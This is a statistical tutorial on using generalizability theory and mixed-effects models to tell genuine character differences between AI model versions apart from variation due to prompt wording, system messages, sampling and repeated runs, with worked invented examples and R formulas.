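# Separating differences between AI model versions from prompt, system-message and sampling variance

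## Why one score per version cannot show a change in character

A large language model is a program that continues text, and companies replace their models every few months. A version is any identifiable release or training checkpoint. Developers and users compare versions on traits that would count as character in a person, such as warmth, caution or a readiness to agree. This is difficult because a model's replies also change with the phrasing of the question, the instructions placed before it and chance. People who design tests for humans have long faced the same problem, and two of their tools apply here. Generalizability theory is a method for estimating how much each source of variation contributes to a score. Those estimates commonly come from a type of regression called a mixed-effects model.

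Suppose a tester sends one message to an older and a newer version of the same model: "My father died last month and I can't concentrate at work." A second model reads both replies and rates their warmth from 1 to 10. The older version gets a 6 and the newer one a 7, and the tester reports that the newer version is warmer.

Several other accounts fit those two numbers equally well. The new version may be warmer toward this sentence and cooler toward "Since my dad passed I've been useless at my job", which asks for the same help. It may react differently to a standing instruction to keep replies short. Or the versions may not differ at all, and the tester happened to draw a kind reply from one and an ordinary reply from the other. (The judge may have wavered too.)

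Developers also publish comparisons with one score per version, based on far more data. At the launch of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic gave each model one overall score for misaligned behavior from an automated audit, and called the new version a modest improvement on Opus 4.6. A modest gap could also appear between two audits of the same version, and one score per version doesn't show how large that variation is.

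Testers collect character scores in a few ways. They may ask the model to rate a questionnaire item, such as "I try to comfort people who are upset", from 1 to 5, have a human or machine judge rate its free writing for a trait, or count how often it refuses a request or agrees with a user's false claim. The weakness of a single reply is easiest to see with refusal counts, because each reply is either a refusal or not. If one version refuses a certain request 30% of the time and another 50%, a single reply from each puts them in the right order 35% of the time, ties them 50% of the time and reverses them 15% of the time.

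### How a model produces a reply

The prompt is everything the model receives as input. In a chat product it usually has at least two parts, the user message and the system message. The user message is what the person typed. The system message is a standing instruction placed before it. The company that built the application normally writes the system message, and the user may never see it. Anthropic describes it as a way to give the model context and instructions, such as a goal or a role, though one of its examples is just a line giving the day's date. An example in OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the model the role of an assistant that turns corporate jargon into plain English. Two people who test "the same model" through different applications may therefore be testing it under different instructions.

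The model handles text in tokens, chunks that OpenAI puts at roughly four characters or three-quarters of an English word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over all the tokens and T is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution. The software then draws a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top-scoring token has a probability of 0.67 at a temperature of 1, 0.87 at 0.5 and 0.51 at 2. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so the software picks the most likely token instead, which means the output is or should be deterministic, according to *The Non-Determinism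 of Small LLMs* (2025).

The model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already sampled, so an early draw can affect everything after it. A reply that happens to open with condolences will probably continue differently from one that opens with tips for concentration, and a judge scoring warmth would rate them differently.

A run is one of several calls to the model made with the same version, wording, system message and temperature. A seed is a number that starts the random-number generator, so the same seed should give the same draws in the same order.

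### Why temperature zero does not remove chance

Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove chance when a model runs on a company's servers. Anthropic warns its customers that results at 0.0 will not be completely deterministic. Horace He explained why in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. In the fast routines on a graphics chip, that order depends partly on batch size, the number of requests processed together, which depends on how busy the server is. Other customers' traffic therefore alters the last digits of the token scores, which determine the choice when two tokens are almost tied.

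He sampled 1,000 replies at temperature zero from an open model, Qwen3-235B, all to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". He got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When he switched to routines that keep the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 replies were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds with these routines and 26 seconds with the standard software. Customers of a hosted service cannot switch to these routines themselves.

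Replies with different wording can still get the same score. For example, whether a reply says Queens or New York City should not affect its score for warmth. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of GPT-5 on the same task, one with checkable answers, and the success rate was close to 96% each time. For 33 of the 43 requirements, every run produced the same number of valid test cases, though the cases themselves could differ. *Reliability*, a chapter in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI evaluation, describes run-to-run variation as usually minimal for right-or-wrong items but warns that open-ended writing can earn different scores from one run to the next. Most character tests are closer to open-ended writing, so it is sensible to measure the variation in the score itself.

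Fixing the seed does not guarantee identical replies. OpenAI described its seed as a "best effort" and paired it with a fingerprint that changes when the company alters the systems that run the model. Microsoft cautions that replies can still vary when both the seed and the fingerprint match, and Cohere warns that updates to a model may invalidate a seed. OpenAI may also be phasing out the setting. A user's forum post, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that it is deprecated in one of the company's interfaces and missing from another.

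Users are also losing control over temperature. GPT-5 does not let them set it. Anthropic has deprecated the setting, and models released after Claude Opus 4.6 do not support it. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores any temperature sent to Claude Sonnet 5 without returning an error. A script that requests replies at temperature zero from Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter would therefore get them only from Sonnet 4.6.

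In such cases, the best a tester can do is leave the settings alone for both versions and report having done so. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) took this approach on 1 September 2026, with 200 calls to each hosted model, no temperature or seed in any request, and a note that the providers' defaults were unknown. If the defaults changed between versions, part of the apparent change in character will come from the change in sampling. This may not matter to a user of the product, who gets the defaults along with the model, but it should matter a good deal to a researcher who wants to know what training did to the model.

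Comparing one score from each version could not show a change in character even if each version gave exactly the same reply every time. That reply would still be only one of the many the model could have given, and repeating it would give no information about the others.

### The spread of replies and the uncertainty of a mean

Suppose the tester in the example runs the same message five times on each version. The older version's warmth scores are 6, 7, 5, 7 and 5, with a mean of 6. The newer version's are 7, 6, 8, 8 and 6, with a mean of 7. Comparing only the first runs gives the original result, while comparing only the second runs gives the opposite one. Of the 25 ways to pair one old score with one new score, 17 favor the newer version, 4 favor the older and 4 are ties.

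Variance puts a number on this spread. It is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of scores:

s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)

For both versions, the squared distances add up to 4, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 1. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, also 1, and it measures the typical distance of a single reply from the average. With only one score, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The simplest reason one score per version cannot show a change in character is that it gives no information about how far the next score might fall from it.

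The standard error measures the uncertainty of the mean. For independent runs, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. With a standard deviation of about 1, five runs give a standard error of 1/√5, or about 0.45, and a hundred would give 0.10. The spread of single replies would stay at about 1, because more runs improve the estimate of the average without making the model steadier. Two versions can therefore differ in their averages beyond reasonable doubt, even though a user who sees one reply from each could easily misjudge which version has the higher average.

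It is also easy to read too much into a small standard error. All hundred runs answered one sentence under one system message, so the 0.10 is the uncertainty about the average reply to that sentence. If the newer version responds less warmly to the other phrasing of the same plea, another thousand runs of this sentence will not show it. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) found that, at temperature zero, reworded prompts produced more distinct replies than exact repeats did, although it counted differences in text and did not score the replies for any trait.

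### From test takers to model versions

Classical test theory, the older account of error in human testing, writes an observed score as a true score plus error, X = T + E. E includes everything that might move a score away from its true value, such as a harsh rater, an unlucky essay topic or a bad night's sleep. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam set out the full form of generalizability theory, which separates this error by source, in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a training module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, writes the newer model as X = T + E₁ + E₂ + …, with a separate term for each source.

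The classical theory also treats different forms of a test as interchangeable, while generalizability theory requires only that they be random draws from the same pool, so one form can be harder than another. The looser assumption suits language models better, because two paraphrases of a question may not draw equally warm replies.

NCME uses the example of a writing test in which 100 people each answer four essay prompts and two raters mark every essay. The people are the objects of measurement, meaning the scores are meant to show differences between them. Prompts and raters are facets, which are sources of variation in the conditions of measurement. The four prompts and two raters stand in for a much larger set of acceptable prompts and raters, which the theory calls a universe, and the question is how well a score from the sample generalizes to the universe.

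Splitting the error by source helps in reducing it. In an average score, variation from essay topics shrinks as the number of topics grows, and variation from raters shrinks as the number of raters grows. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that adding test items does nothing if the problem is disagreement among raters. The tester who ran one sentence a hundred times made the same mistake, putting all the effort into repeat runs when the doubt was about wording.

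The same reasoning makes some high reliability figures less reassuring. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for researchers who have models rate the properties of words, reports correlations that mostly exceed .96 between two runs. This is test-retest reliability, which compares results for the same items on two occasions. NCME notes that such a coefficient counts variation between occasions as error but leaves out variation between items, and that reliability is almost always no higher, and often lower, when both the items and the occasion change. A correlation also compares only the ordering of the words, so it would not change if every rating rose by a point in the second run. Someone looking for a change in warmth between versions wants to detect that kind of uniform shift.

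The theory can be applied to models by replacing the student with the version, essay prompts with wordings and system messages, occasions with runs, and the rater with the judge. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same kind of substitution for benchmarks. In its opening example, the top two of ten models swap places when a colleague repeats the evaluation with a slightly different prompt template, another random seed and other annotators. If one model beats another on one template and loses on the next, their ranking depends on the prompt as much as on the models.

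The tester also has to define the universe. It might be every message from a bereaved user of a general chat product, or only messages under one company's system message, and a version could be warmer than another in the first universe but no different in the second. The analogy with students is weaker on another point, because a hundred students in a writing test stand for thousands more, while a product line may offer only two or three versions and the developer wants to know about those in particular.

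NCME uses the measurement theorist Robert Brennan's term "the problem of one" for designs with a single condition of some facet. Such a design confounds the effects of at least two facets, and the analyst cannot estimate how much that facet contributes. Leaving the facet out of the analysis biases the reliability figures. The tester with the grieving message had one wording, one system message, one run and one judge. A modest improvement would be to run two wordings twice each on both versions. Those eight replies are far too few for good estimates, but they would show whether the gap between versions keeps its direction when the wording changes, and how much the scores vary between identical runs.

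## How scores are split into variance components

Running two wordings of a prompt twice on each version can show whether the same version scores higher each time. To measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the version and how much from everything else, a tester needs a larger grid of scores and an equation that treats each score as a sum of effects.

In a crossed grid, every version answers every wording under every system message. Each combination is a cell, and the tester makes several runs in each. The runs nest within the cells, because the first run in one cell has no connection with the first run in another. For version v, wording p (for phrasing), system message s and run r, the score is

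Xᵥₚₛᵣ = μ + Vᵥ + Pₚ + Sₛ + (VP)ᵥₚ + (VS)ᵥₛ + (PS)ₚₛ + (VPS)ᵥₚₛ + Eᵥₚₛᵣ

If the score measures warmth, the grand mean μ is the average warmth over all the versions, wordings and system messages of interest. Vᵥ is how far version v's average warmth over all conditions is above or below μ, which is usually what the tester wants to know. Pₚ is how much wording p raises or lowers the warmth of every version alike. For example, every version might reply more warmly to "My father died last month and I can't concentrate at work" than to "Since my dad passed I've been useless at my job". Sₛ is the same kind of effect for system message s. An instruction to keep replies short probably makes every version a little less warm.

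The interaction terms describe effects that depend on a combination of factors. (VP)ᵥₚ is the version-by-wording interaction, as when a version is warmer than the others toward the first sentence but not the second. (VS)ᵥₛ would be large if one version followed the brevity instruction more strictly than the rest and lost more warmth under it. (PS)ₚₛ is the wording-by-system-message interaction, as when the brevity instruction removes the condolences from replies to one wording but not the other, whichever version is answering. (VPS)ᵥₚₛ is the effect specific to one version answering one wording under one system message. Eᵥₚₛᵣ is run error, the difference between a single run's score and the long-run average for its cell.

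An interaction is what remains of a cell's average after the main effects have had their say. For version and wording,

(VP)ᵥₚ = (average of v on p) − (average of v) − (average of p) + μ

The model takes the effects to be uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

σ²(X) = σ²(v) + σ²(p) + σ²(s) + σ²(vp) + σ²(vs) + σ²(ps) + σ²(vps) + σ²(e)

Each term on the right is a variance component, the variance that one source contributes to a single score. For example, the version component σ²(v) is the average squared difference between a version's long-run average score and μ.

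Authors define the last terms of the equation differently. For people, essay prompts and raters, Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, uses seven effects. The last is a residual that combines the three-way interaction with every source of error the design leaves out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates the noise between repeated calls from a cell-level error that includes all interactions of three or more factors. Messing found some three-way interactions statistically significant but too small to matter. This may not hold for character scores, but a tester with several runs per cell can check whether it does.

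### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester gives versions A, B and C four wordings of the same plea, all under one system message, and runs each wording twice on each version. A judge scores warmth from 1 to 10 in half points. The cell means are:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
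| Version B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Version C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Mean | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.0 |

The two runs in each cell score half a point above and half a point below the cell's mean, so A's scores on wording 1 are 2.5 and 3.5.

The first step is to calculate a mean square for each source of variance. The mean square is the sum of the squared deviations, each multiplied by the number of scores it is based on, divided by the degrees of freedom (the number of deviations that are free to vary).

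The version averages differ from the grand mean by −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The squares of these differences add up to 0.5, and multiplying by the eight scores in each average gives a sum of squares of 4. Three versions have two degrees of freedom, so the mean square is 2. The wording averages differ from the grand mean by −1, 0, 0 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 2, and multiplying by the six scores in each average gives a sum of squares of 12. Four wordings have three degrees of freedom, so the mean square is 4.

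For the interaction, the tester calculates what each cell would contain if the version and wording effects added up. For A on wording 2, the expected value is 3.5 + 4 − 4 = 3.5, but the cell contains 3, a deviation of −0.5. B's four cells match their expected values exactly, while the eight cells of A and C are each off by 0.5. The squared deviations add up to 2, or 4 after counting both runs. With 2 × 3 = 6 degrees of freedom, the mean square is 0.667. For runs, each of the 24 single scores lies 0.5 from its cell mean, so the sum of squares is 6. Each of the 12 cells contributes one degree of freedom, so the mean square is 6 / 12 = 0.5.

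A mean square is not yet a variance component. Even if the three versions were equally warm in the long run, their averages in this grid would differ, partly through chance in the runs and partly because some of the four wordings happened to suit one version better than another. The version mean square includes both. Its expected value, the average it would have over many repetitions of the whole experiment, shows how much of each:

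E(MS for runs) = σ²(e)

E(MS for interaction) = σ²(e) + 2σ²(vp)

E(MS for wordings) = σ²(e) + 2σ²(vp) + 6σ²(p)

E(MS for versions) = σ²(e) + 2σ²(vp) + 8σ²(v)

The multipliers are the numbers of scores behind each average: two per cell, six per wording and eight per version. The formulas assume that the versions and wordings are random samples from larger sets, which is easier to believe of the wordings. The tester then sets each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solves from the top:

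σ²(e) = 0.5

σ²(vp) = (0.667 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.083

σ²(p) = (4 − 0.667) / 6 = 0.556

σ²(v) = (2 − 0.667) / 8 = 0.167

Stanford AIMS Lab calls this the method of moments and considers it the crudest of the common approaches, but also the one that needs the least computation. Likelihood methods, which most current software uses, give the same estimates on a complete grid like this one as long as none are negative.

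| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 4 | 2 | 2.000 | 0.167 | 13% |
| Wording | 12 | 3 | 4.000 | 0.556 | 43% |
| Version-by-wording | 4 | 6 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 6% |
| Run | 6 | 12 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 38% |

Each share is a fraction of the variance in individual warmth scores, and the version accounts for about an eighth of it. The square roots of the variance components are easier to interpret because they are in points on the warmth scale. They are about 0.4 for versions, 0.7 for wordings, 0.3 for the interaction and 0.7 for runs.

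The interaction component is only 0.083, although version C seems warmer than A only on certain wordings in the table of means. The two tie on wordings 1 and 3, and C leads by two points on wordings 2 and 4. But each cell mean averages just two runs, so with a run variance of 0.5, chance alone would give these means a variance of 0.25. That is three-quarters of the 0.333 variance of the interaction deviations, which leaves 0.083 for the interaction itself. More runs would show whether the pattern is real.

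### The generalizability coefficient and the dependability index

The tester will compare averages over four wordings, with two runs of each wording. These averages are steadier than single scores, by an amount that depends on how the scores are used.

If the question is which version is warmer, the wording main effect does no harm. Every version answered the same four wordings, so a wording that draws kind replies lifts all three averages equally. The errors that can disturb the comparison are the interaction, averaged over four wordings, and run error, averaged over eight scores:

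relative error variance = 0.083/4 + 0.5/8 = 0.083

The generalizability coefficient is the version component divided by itself plus this error:

0.167 / (0.167 + 0.083) = 0.67

NCME describes the coefficient as the expected squared correlation between observed scores and universe scores. A version's universe score is the average it would get over every acceptable condition. With one facet, the coefficient equals Cronbach's alpha, a reliability statistic for questionnaires. Applying the alpha formula to the four columns of cell means also gives 0.67.

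If the level of the score matters, the choice of wordings becomes a source of error too. A company might release a version only if its average warmth is at least 4. Version C passes with 4.5, but another four wordings might be harder to answer warmly and pull every version below the line. The dependability index therefore counts the wording component, also divided by four:

absolute error variance = 0.083 + 0.556/4 = 0.222

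dependability index = 0.167 / (0.167 + 0.222) = 0.43

The index can never exceed the coefficient, and the gap between them depends on how much the conditions differ in their main effects. In NCME's writing test, which has three essay prompts and two raters, the index is 0.68 and the coefficient is 0.74. The essay prompts in that test account for only about 9% of the variance in a single score, compared with 43% for the invented wordings.

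If each version answers its own four wordings, one version might score higher because its wordings were easier. NCME shows that the relative error in this nested design is as large as the absolute error, so in the invented example the generalizability coefficient would also drop to 0.43. Testing a new version on fresh wordings and comparing it with an old version's published average has the same problem. Reusing the old wordings takes no extra work and removes the problem, at least for the wording main effect.

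With only one score per version, the same components give a coefficient of 0.22 and an index of 0.13.

A large interaction between model and wording makes a comparison of models unreliable, even when the wording component itself is harmless. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) treated four open models as the objects of measurement and scored them from their internal activations. Researchers have used this score to judge how well a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Each score requires a pair of prompt framings, one that announces a test and one that reads like normal use, and Noël tried 36 pairs. For a score from a single pair, the generalizability coefficient was 0.018 and the dependability index was 0.014. Most of the remaining variance lay in how each model responded to each pair. The order of the models changed from one pair to the next, so even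 their ranking was unreliable.

The names of these statistics do not reliably identify their formulas. In one chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab uses "generalizability coefficient" both for the ratio without the item main effect and for a ratio that includes it. For a single response, NCME calls the second ratio the index of dependability. Comparing two published coefficients therefore requires checking what each denominator includes.

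### Negative estimates

A variance cannot be negative, but an estimate of one can. Suppose the cell means in the example stay the same and the two runs lie a full point above and below them. The run mean square rises to 2. The interaction mean square depends only on the cell means and stays at 0.667, so the interaction component becomes

(0.667 − 2) / 2 = −0.667

If single runs vary this much, averages of two runs should differ more than those in the table do. The cell means happened to fall unusually close together, so subtracting the expected noise left a negative variance estimate. Shavelson and Webb (1981) already listed negative estimates among the known problems in *Generalizability Theory*, a review of research from 1973 to 1980.

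The usual remedy is to replace the negative value with zero, and NCME adds that a larger sample may solve the problem. The tester can set the interaction to zero in two ways. If the tester changes only that value, the version component stays at 0.167. If the tester instead drops the interaction from the model and re-estimates the other components, the interaction and run mean squares both estimate run variance. Pooling them gives (4 + 24) / (6 + 12) = 1.56, and the version component falls to (2 − 1.56) / 8 = 0.06. NCME notes that different estimation methods usually give very similar results unless negative components are present. Here the second method makes the version component about two-thirds smaller, so a report should say which method was used.

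Programs that do not allow negative values stop at zero, the boundary of the permitted range. In a secondary analysis of seven models from three families, Noël got a boundary estimate for the family component, while the family-by-prompt interaction took 9.3% of the variance. That does not establish that model families are alike. With three families there is very little information about how much families vary, and adding a fourth raised the resulting coefficient sharply. (Noël treats that rise with suspicion, because the new family's models cover a different range of sizes.)

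### What one run or one system message hides

If the tester had made only one run per cell, there would be no spread within cells from which to calculate a run mean square. The interaction mean square would still have an expected value of σ²(vp) + σ²(e), but the tester could not separate the two components. In the invented example, their sum is 0.583. With only that figure, the tester would not know whether to add more runs, which reduce only the run error, or more wordings, which reduce both components.

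The version component can still be estimated despite this loss, because the calculation subtracts the fused term as a whole, but other analyses are affected. *Brittlebench* (2026) measures how far rewording a test item changes whether models get it right, with one run per item and rewording. Its equation nests the rewordings within items, so any run-to-run variation is counted in the prompt component. The paper assumes this variation is negligible under nearly deterministic settings, but it calls the component an upper bound on the effect of the prompt because models accessed through a company's interface may still vary between runs. Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, make the broader criticism that most evaluations use a single run, and that the ignored sampling variance then inflates the apparent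 effects of the prompt and the choice of model.

When the score is 0 or 1, as with refusals, a version that refuses with probability P has a run variance of P(1 − P). This is 0.21 for a version that refuses 30% of the time and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for one that refuses half the time. With only one reply per cell, an odd reaction to a particular item can't be distinguished from chance, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out for right-or-wrong answers.

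The invented example also has only one system message, which is harder to notice because the table of results looks complete. The terms that involve s have not disappeared. The system message's main effect has shifted the grand mean, and each interaction with it has joined another term. What the example reports as the version component is really

σ²(v) + σ²(vs) = 0.167

The wording component likewise includes σ²(ps), and the version-by-wording component includes σ²(vps). If C is warmer than A only because it responds better to this one instruction, the calculation still counts the difference as a version effect. This is another case of the "problem of one", which Brennan (2017) discusses at length in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*. Extra runs and wordings cannot fix it. The tester needs a second system message, preferably several, or has to limit the claim to the one tested.

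### Why the shares depend on the sample

The 13% version share partly reflects which versions and wordings the tester chose, so it does not describe warmth in language models in general. Leaving out version B and recalculating with the same scores for the other versions raises the version share from 13% to 21%, lowers the wording share from 43% to 21%, and raises the interaction share from 6% to 26%. Versions A and C are the two extremes, so they look more different without B between them.

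The choice of wordings matters even more. On wordings 1 and 3 the versions have identical means, so a tester who used only those two would report a version share of 0%. On wordings 2 and 4 each version is one point warmer than the one before it, and the version share is 50%. (In both halves the interaction estimate is −0.25, taken here as zero.) The version share can also fall when the versions haven't changed, because adding a wording that makes every version equally curt increases the wording component and so the total. Reporting the components themselves, in squared points of a stated scale, is therefore safer than reporting percentages alone.

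A single prompt wording can greatly change the share of variance attributed to the prompt. In Messing's test of models on multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt variants, and the terms involving the prompt made up 2.7% of the variance of the estimated average. A fifth variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies were cut off. Had Messing included that variant and marked the cut-off replies as wrong, the prompt's share would have been 70%. Messing excluded it under a rule that all variants must keep the same task, content and answer format. The rule is reasonable, since a missing instruction changes the task, but testers should write down such a rule before seeing the scores, because someone free to drop wordings afterwards could make the wording component almost any size.

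Noël faced the opposite suspicion, that an unusually varied set of prompts had created the variance. Noël replied that results from two earlier studies, each with its own prompt, fell within the range the 36 pairs produced. But Noël concedes that the size of the prompt component depends on the design, because the pairs were planned, not sampled from what researchers actually write.

The components also depend on the scoring method. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) studies what models write about brands in different languages. It warns that its language component describes automated sentiment scores from one pipeline and cannot show a general effect of language on a brand's reputation. Similarly, a version component for warmth describes warmth as one judge scored it under one set of instructions.

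Finally, a component estimated from a few versions is very imprecise. Three versions give only two degrees of freedom so, if the effects follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the expected version mean square in the example runs from about 0.5 to 79. That range is compatible with a version component of zero or of nearly 10. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) illustrates the same kind of study with five recruits and warns that a real one should use a large sample, which a product line with three versions cannot provide. Noël's main estimates rest on four models. Noël repeated the analysis on two other series of models, and the generalizability coefficients across all three series ranged from 0.012 to 0.263. The model accounted for only a small share of the variance in each series, but Noël accepts that the exact figures do not carry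 over from one series to another.

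## Choosing and fitting the mixed-effects model

Before fitting a mixed-effects model, the tester has to decide which differences to measure and which conditions to treat as samples from a larger set. Most testers want to know whether the new version is warmer than the old one, and by how much. For this, the model estimates an average for each named version and treats wordings, runs and other conditions as samples. Three versions are too few to estimate reliably how much versions vary in general, but most testers do not need that estimate.

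### When the version counts as error

In the same grid of scores, a difference between model versions can be error or signal, depending on the purpose. A school that grades essays with a language model wants each essay to get the same grade from every version, so it treats the difference as error. A tester checking whether a model's character has changed is trying to measure that difference.

aiEvalR's *The Generalizability-Theory Core*, the guide to a software package for evaluating AI systems, takes the school's side. It makes the task the object of measurement and treats the prompt, the model version and the run as sources of error. Its demonstration simulates 20 tasks, each scored under three prompts by two models in two runs, with variances of 1.00 for tasks, 0.25 for prompts, 0.09 for models, 0.04 for runs and 0.25 for everything else. With tasks as the objects, these figures give a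 dependability index of 0.86 for that design. If the models become the objects and the tasks a source of error, the index falls to 0.37.

Hardy and Kim (2026) also count the model as a source of error in *Knowledge without Wisdom*. They had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, then calculated the squared difference between each rating and an estimate of how much the teacher's pupils had learned. The choice of model accounted for about 7% of the variation in that squared difference, and the choice of prompt for about 2%. Because the differences are squared, a model that rates too generously and one that rates too harshly by the same amount have the same error, so the 7% does not measure how much models differ in their judgments.

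*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, assigns the roles in yet another way. Its generalizability coefficient treats the prompt as the object of measurement and the model as one of the sources of error. A published coefficient of 0.9 may therefore describe how reliably a study distinguishes essays, prompts or versions, and only a coefficient with version variance in the numerator is relevant to a change in character.

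### Which effects are fixed and which are random

For a fixed effect, the model estimates a separate value for each level tested, and the conclusions apply only to those levels. For a random effect, the model treats the levels as a sample from a population and estimates that population's variance.

When comparing two named versions, version should be a fixed effect, because a variance estimated from two levels has only one degree of freedom. If version effects follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for that variance runs from a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times the estimate, even when the tester knows both versions' averages perfectly. With 30 versions, it would run from 0.6 to 1.8 times the estimate. Treating version as a random effect therefore makes sense for someone who samples 30 checkpoints from a training run, or releases from many companies, to estimate how much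 versions vary. Messing also treats the model as a fixed effect, but because evaluators usually choose their models on purpose and have no population of models in mind.

Wording is usually a random effect, because users will phrase the same plea in ways the tester did not think of. This works only if the wordings measure the same construct and are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the expected scores. Messing's rule for prompt variants, which excluded the one that cut replies off, also requires the same reasoning level and scoring method throughout. The two messages about a father's death would pass, but "List five ways to concentrate after a bereavement" is a different question that needs its own paraphrases, because it asks for a list and most models would probably answer it less warmly.

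A full test has several questions, and each paraphrase belongs to only one of them, so paraphrases are nested within questions. A template that the tester puts in front of every question, such as "Be honest with me", is instead crossed with questions. The labels in the data file have to reflect this difference. If the tester numbers the paraphrases from 1 to 4 within each question and gives the software only that number, the software will treat every paraphrase numbered 1 as the same condition and estimate a common effect that doesn't exist.

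Questions can also be treated as fixed or random, and the choice changes what an average score means. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the variation from which questions were chosen for the test. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes. The usual standard error, calculated over questions, suits generalized accuracy and is too wide for benchmark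 accuracy. Likewise, a new model version may refuse clearly more of the 50 requests in a test, yet the test may give only weak evidence that it refuses more requests in general.

System messages can go either way. A company with three system messages in production should treat them as fixed, while a researcher who wants to describe deployments at large needs a sample of them and should treat it as random. Huebner, Skar and Huang, in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, explain what this does to the arithmetic, using 419 school texts that two raters scored on eight scales. If the eight scales are the only ones of interest, a pupil's particular strength on some of them is part of what the score should measure. The interaction between pupils and scales, divided by the number of scales, then moves from the error into the signal. For versions and system messages, the signal becomes

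σ²(v) + σ²(vs)/nₛ

where nₛ is the number of system messages. Suppose σ²(v) is 0.15, σ²(vs) is 0.12 and there are three messages. With fixed messages, the signal is 0.19 and this source adds no error. With random messages, the signal is 0.15 and the other 0.04 is error, so the generalizability coefficient cannot exceed 0.79 however many runs the tester makes. Fixing the messages raises the coefficient without any new data, but the conclusion then covers only those three.

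Temperature is best treated as a fixed effect. Messing compares it to a dose, since the experimenter sets its values rather than sampling them from a population. Its effects are not linear, so estimating a separate effect for each temperature is safer than fitting a single slope. Testers cannot always run every model at the same temperature. In *CoMPASS*, a test of how far models encourage users' emotional attachment, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) ran six models at 0.7 and two OpenAI models at 1.0, the only setting those two accept. No analysis of these data can separate the effect of that temperature from the effect of being an OpenAI model.

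Runs nest within cells. The simulation in aiEvalR instead gives run 1 a single effect that every task, prompt and model shares. That would suit a human exam held on two days, since everyone who sat it on the first day was tested in the same heat. Runs of a language model share nothing like this, apart from any change in the hosted service between days. Using the same seed for both versions doesn't link their runs either, because each version uses its own probabilities to turn the same random number into a token. A draw of 0.60 might select "sorry" from one version and "that" from the other, after which the two replies continue from different text.

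If the tester asks an AI model several questions in one conversation, the replies depend on one another. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore makes the independently started session the experimental unit and crosses it with the questions. The data file then needs a session label, and the mixed-effects model needs a random effect for session.

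### A formula for two named versions

Many researchers fit these models with lme4, a package for the statistical language R. For one question with several wordings and system messages, the model is

```
score ~ version + (1 | wording) + (1 | system)
        + (1 | version:wording) + (1 | version:system)
        + (1 | wording:system) + (1 | version:wording:system)
```

The score goes to the left of the tilde. A plain term such as `version` is a fixed effect, and its coefficient is the difference in score between the new version and the old one. A term in parentheses gives each level its own shift, and the software estimates the variance of those shifts. A colon combines labels, so `version:wording` has a separate level for each combination of version and wording.

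| Term | What it estimates in a warmth test |
|---|---|
| `version` | The average gap between the two versions |
| `(1 \| wording)` | How far wordings raise or lower both versions together |
| `(1 \| system)` | How far system messages do the same |
| `(1 \| version:wording)` | How far a version's warmth toward one wording departs from its usual level, beyond what the wording does to both |
| `(1 \| version:system)` | The same for system messages |
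| `(1 \| wording:system)` | How far a wording and a system message have a joint effect on both versions |
| `(1 \| version:wording:system)` | What is peculiar to one cell |

The formula has no term for runs because each row of data is one run, so the residual (the variation the other terms don't explain) is run error. With only one run per cell, the last term can't be separated from the residual, and the tester has to delete it. A test with several questions also needs `(1 | question)`, `(1 | version:question)` and a unique label for every wording. If there are only three system messages, `version * system` can replace the random terms `(1 | system)` and `(1 | version:system)`. It gives a separate version gap for each message, which is probably what a company with three products wants to know.

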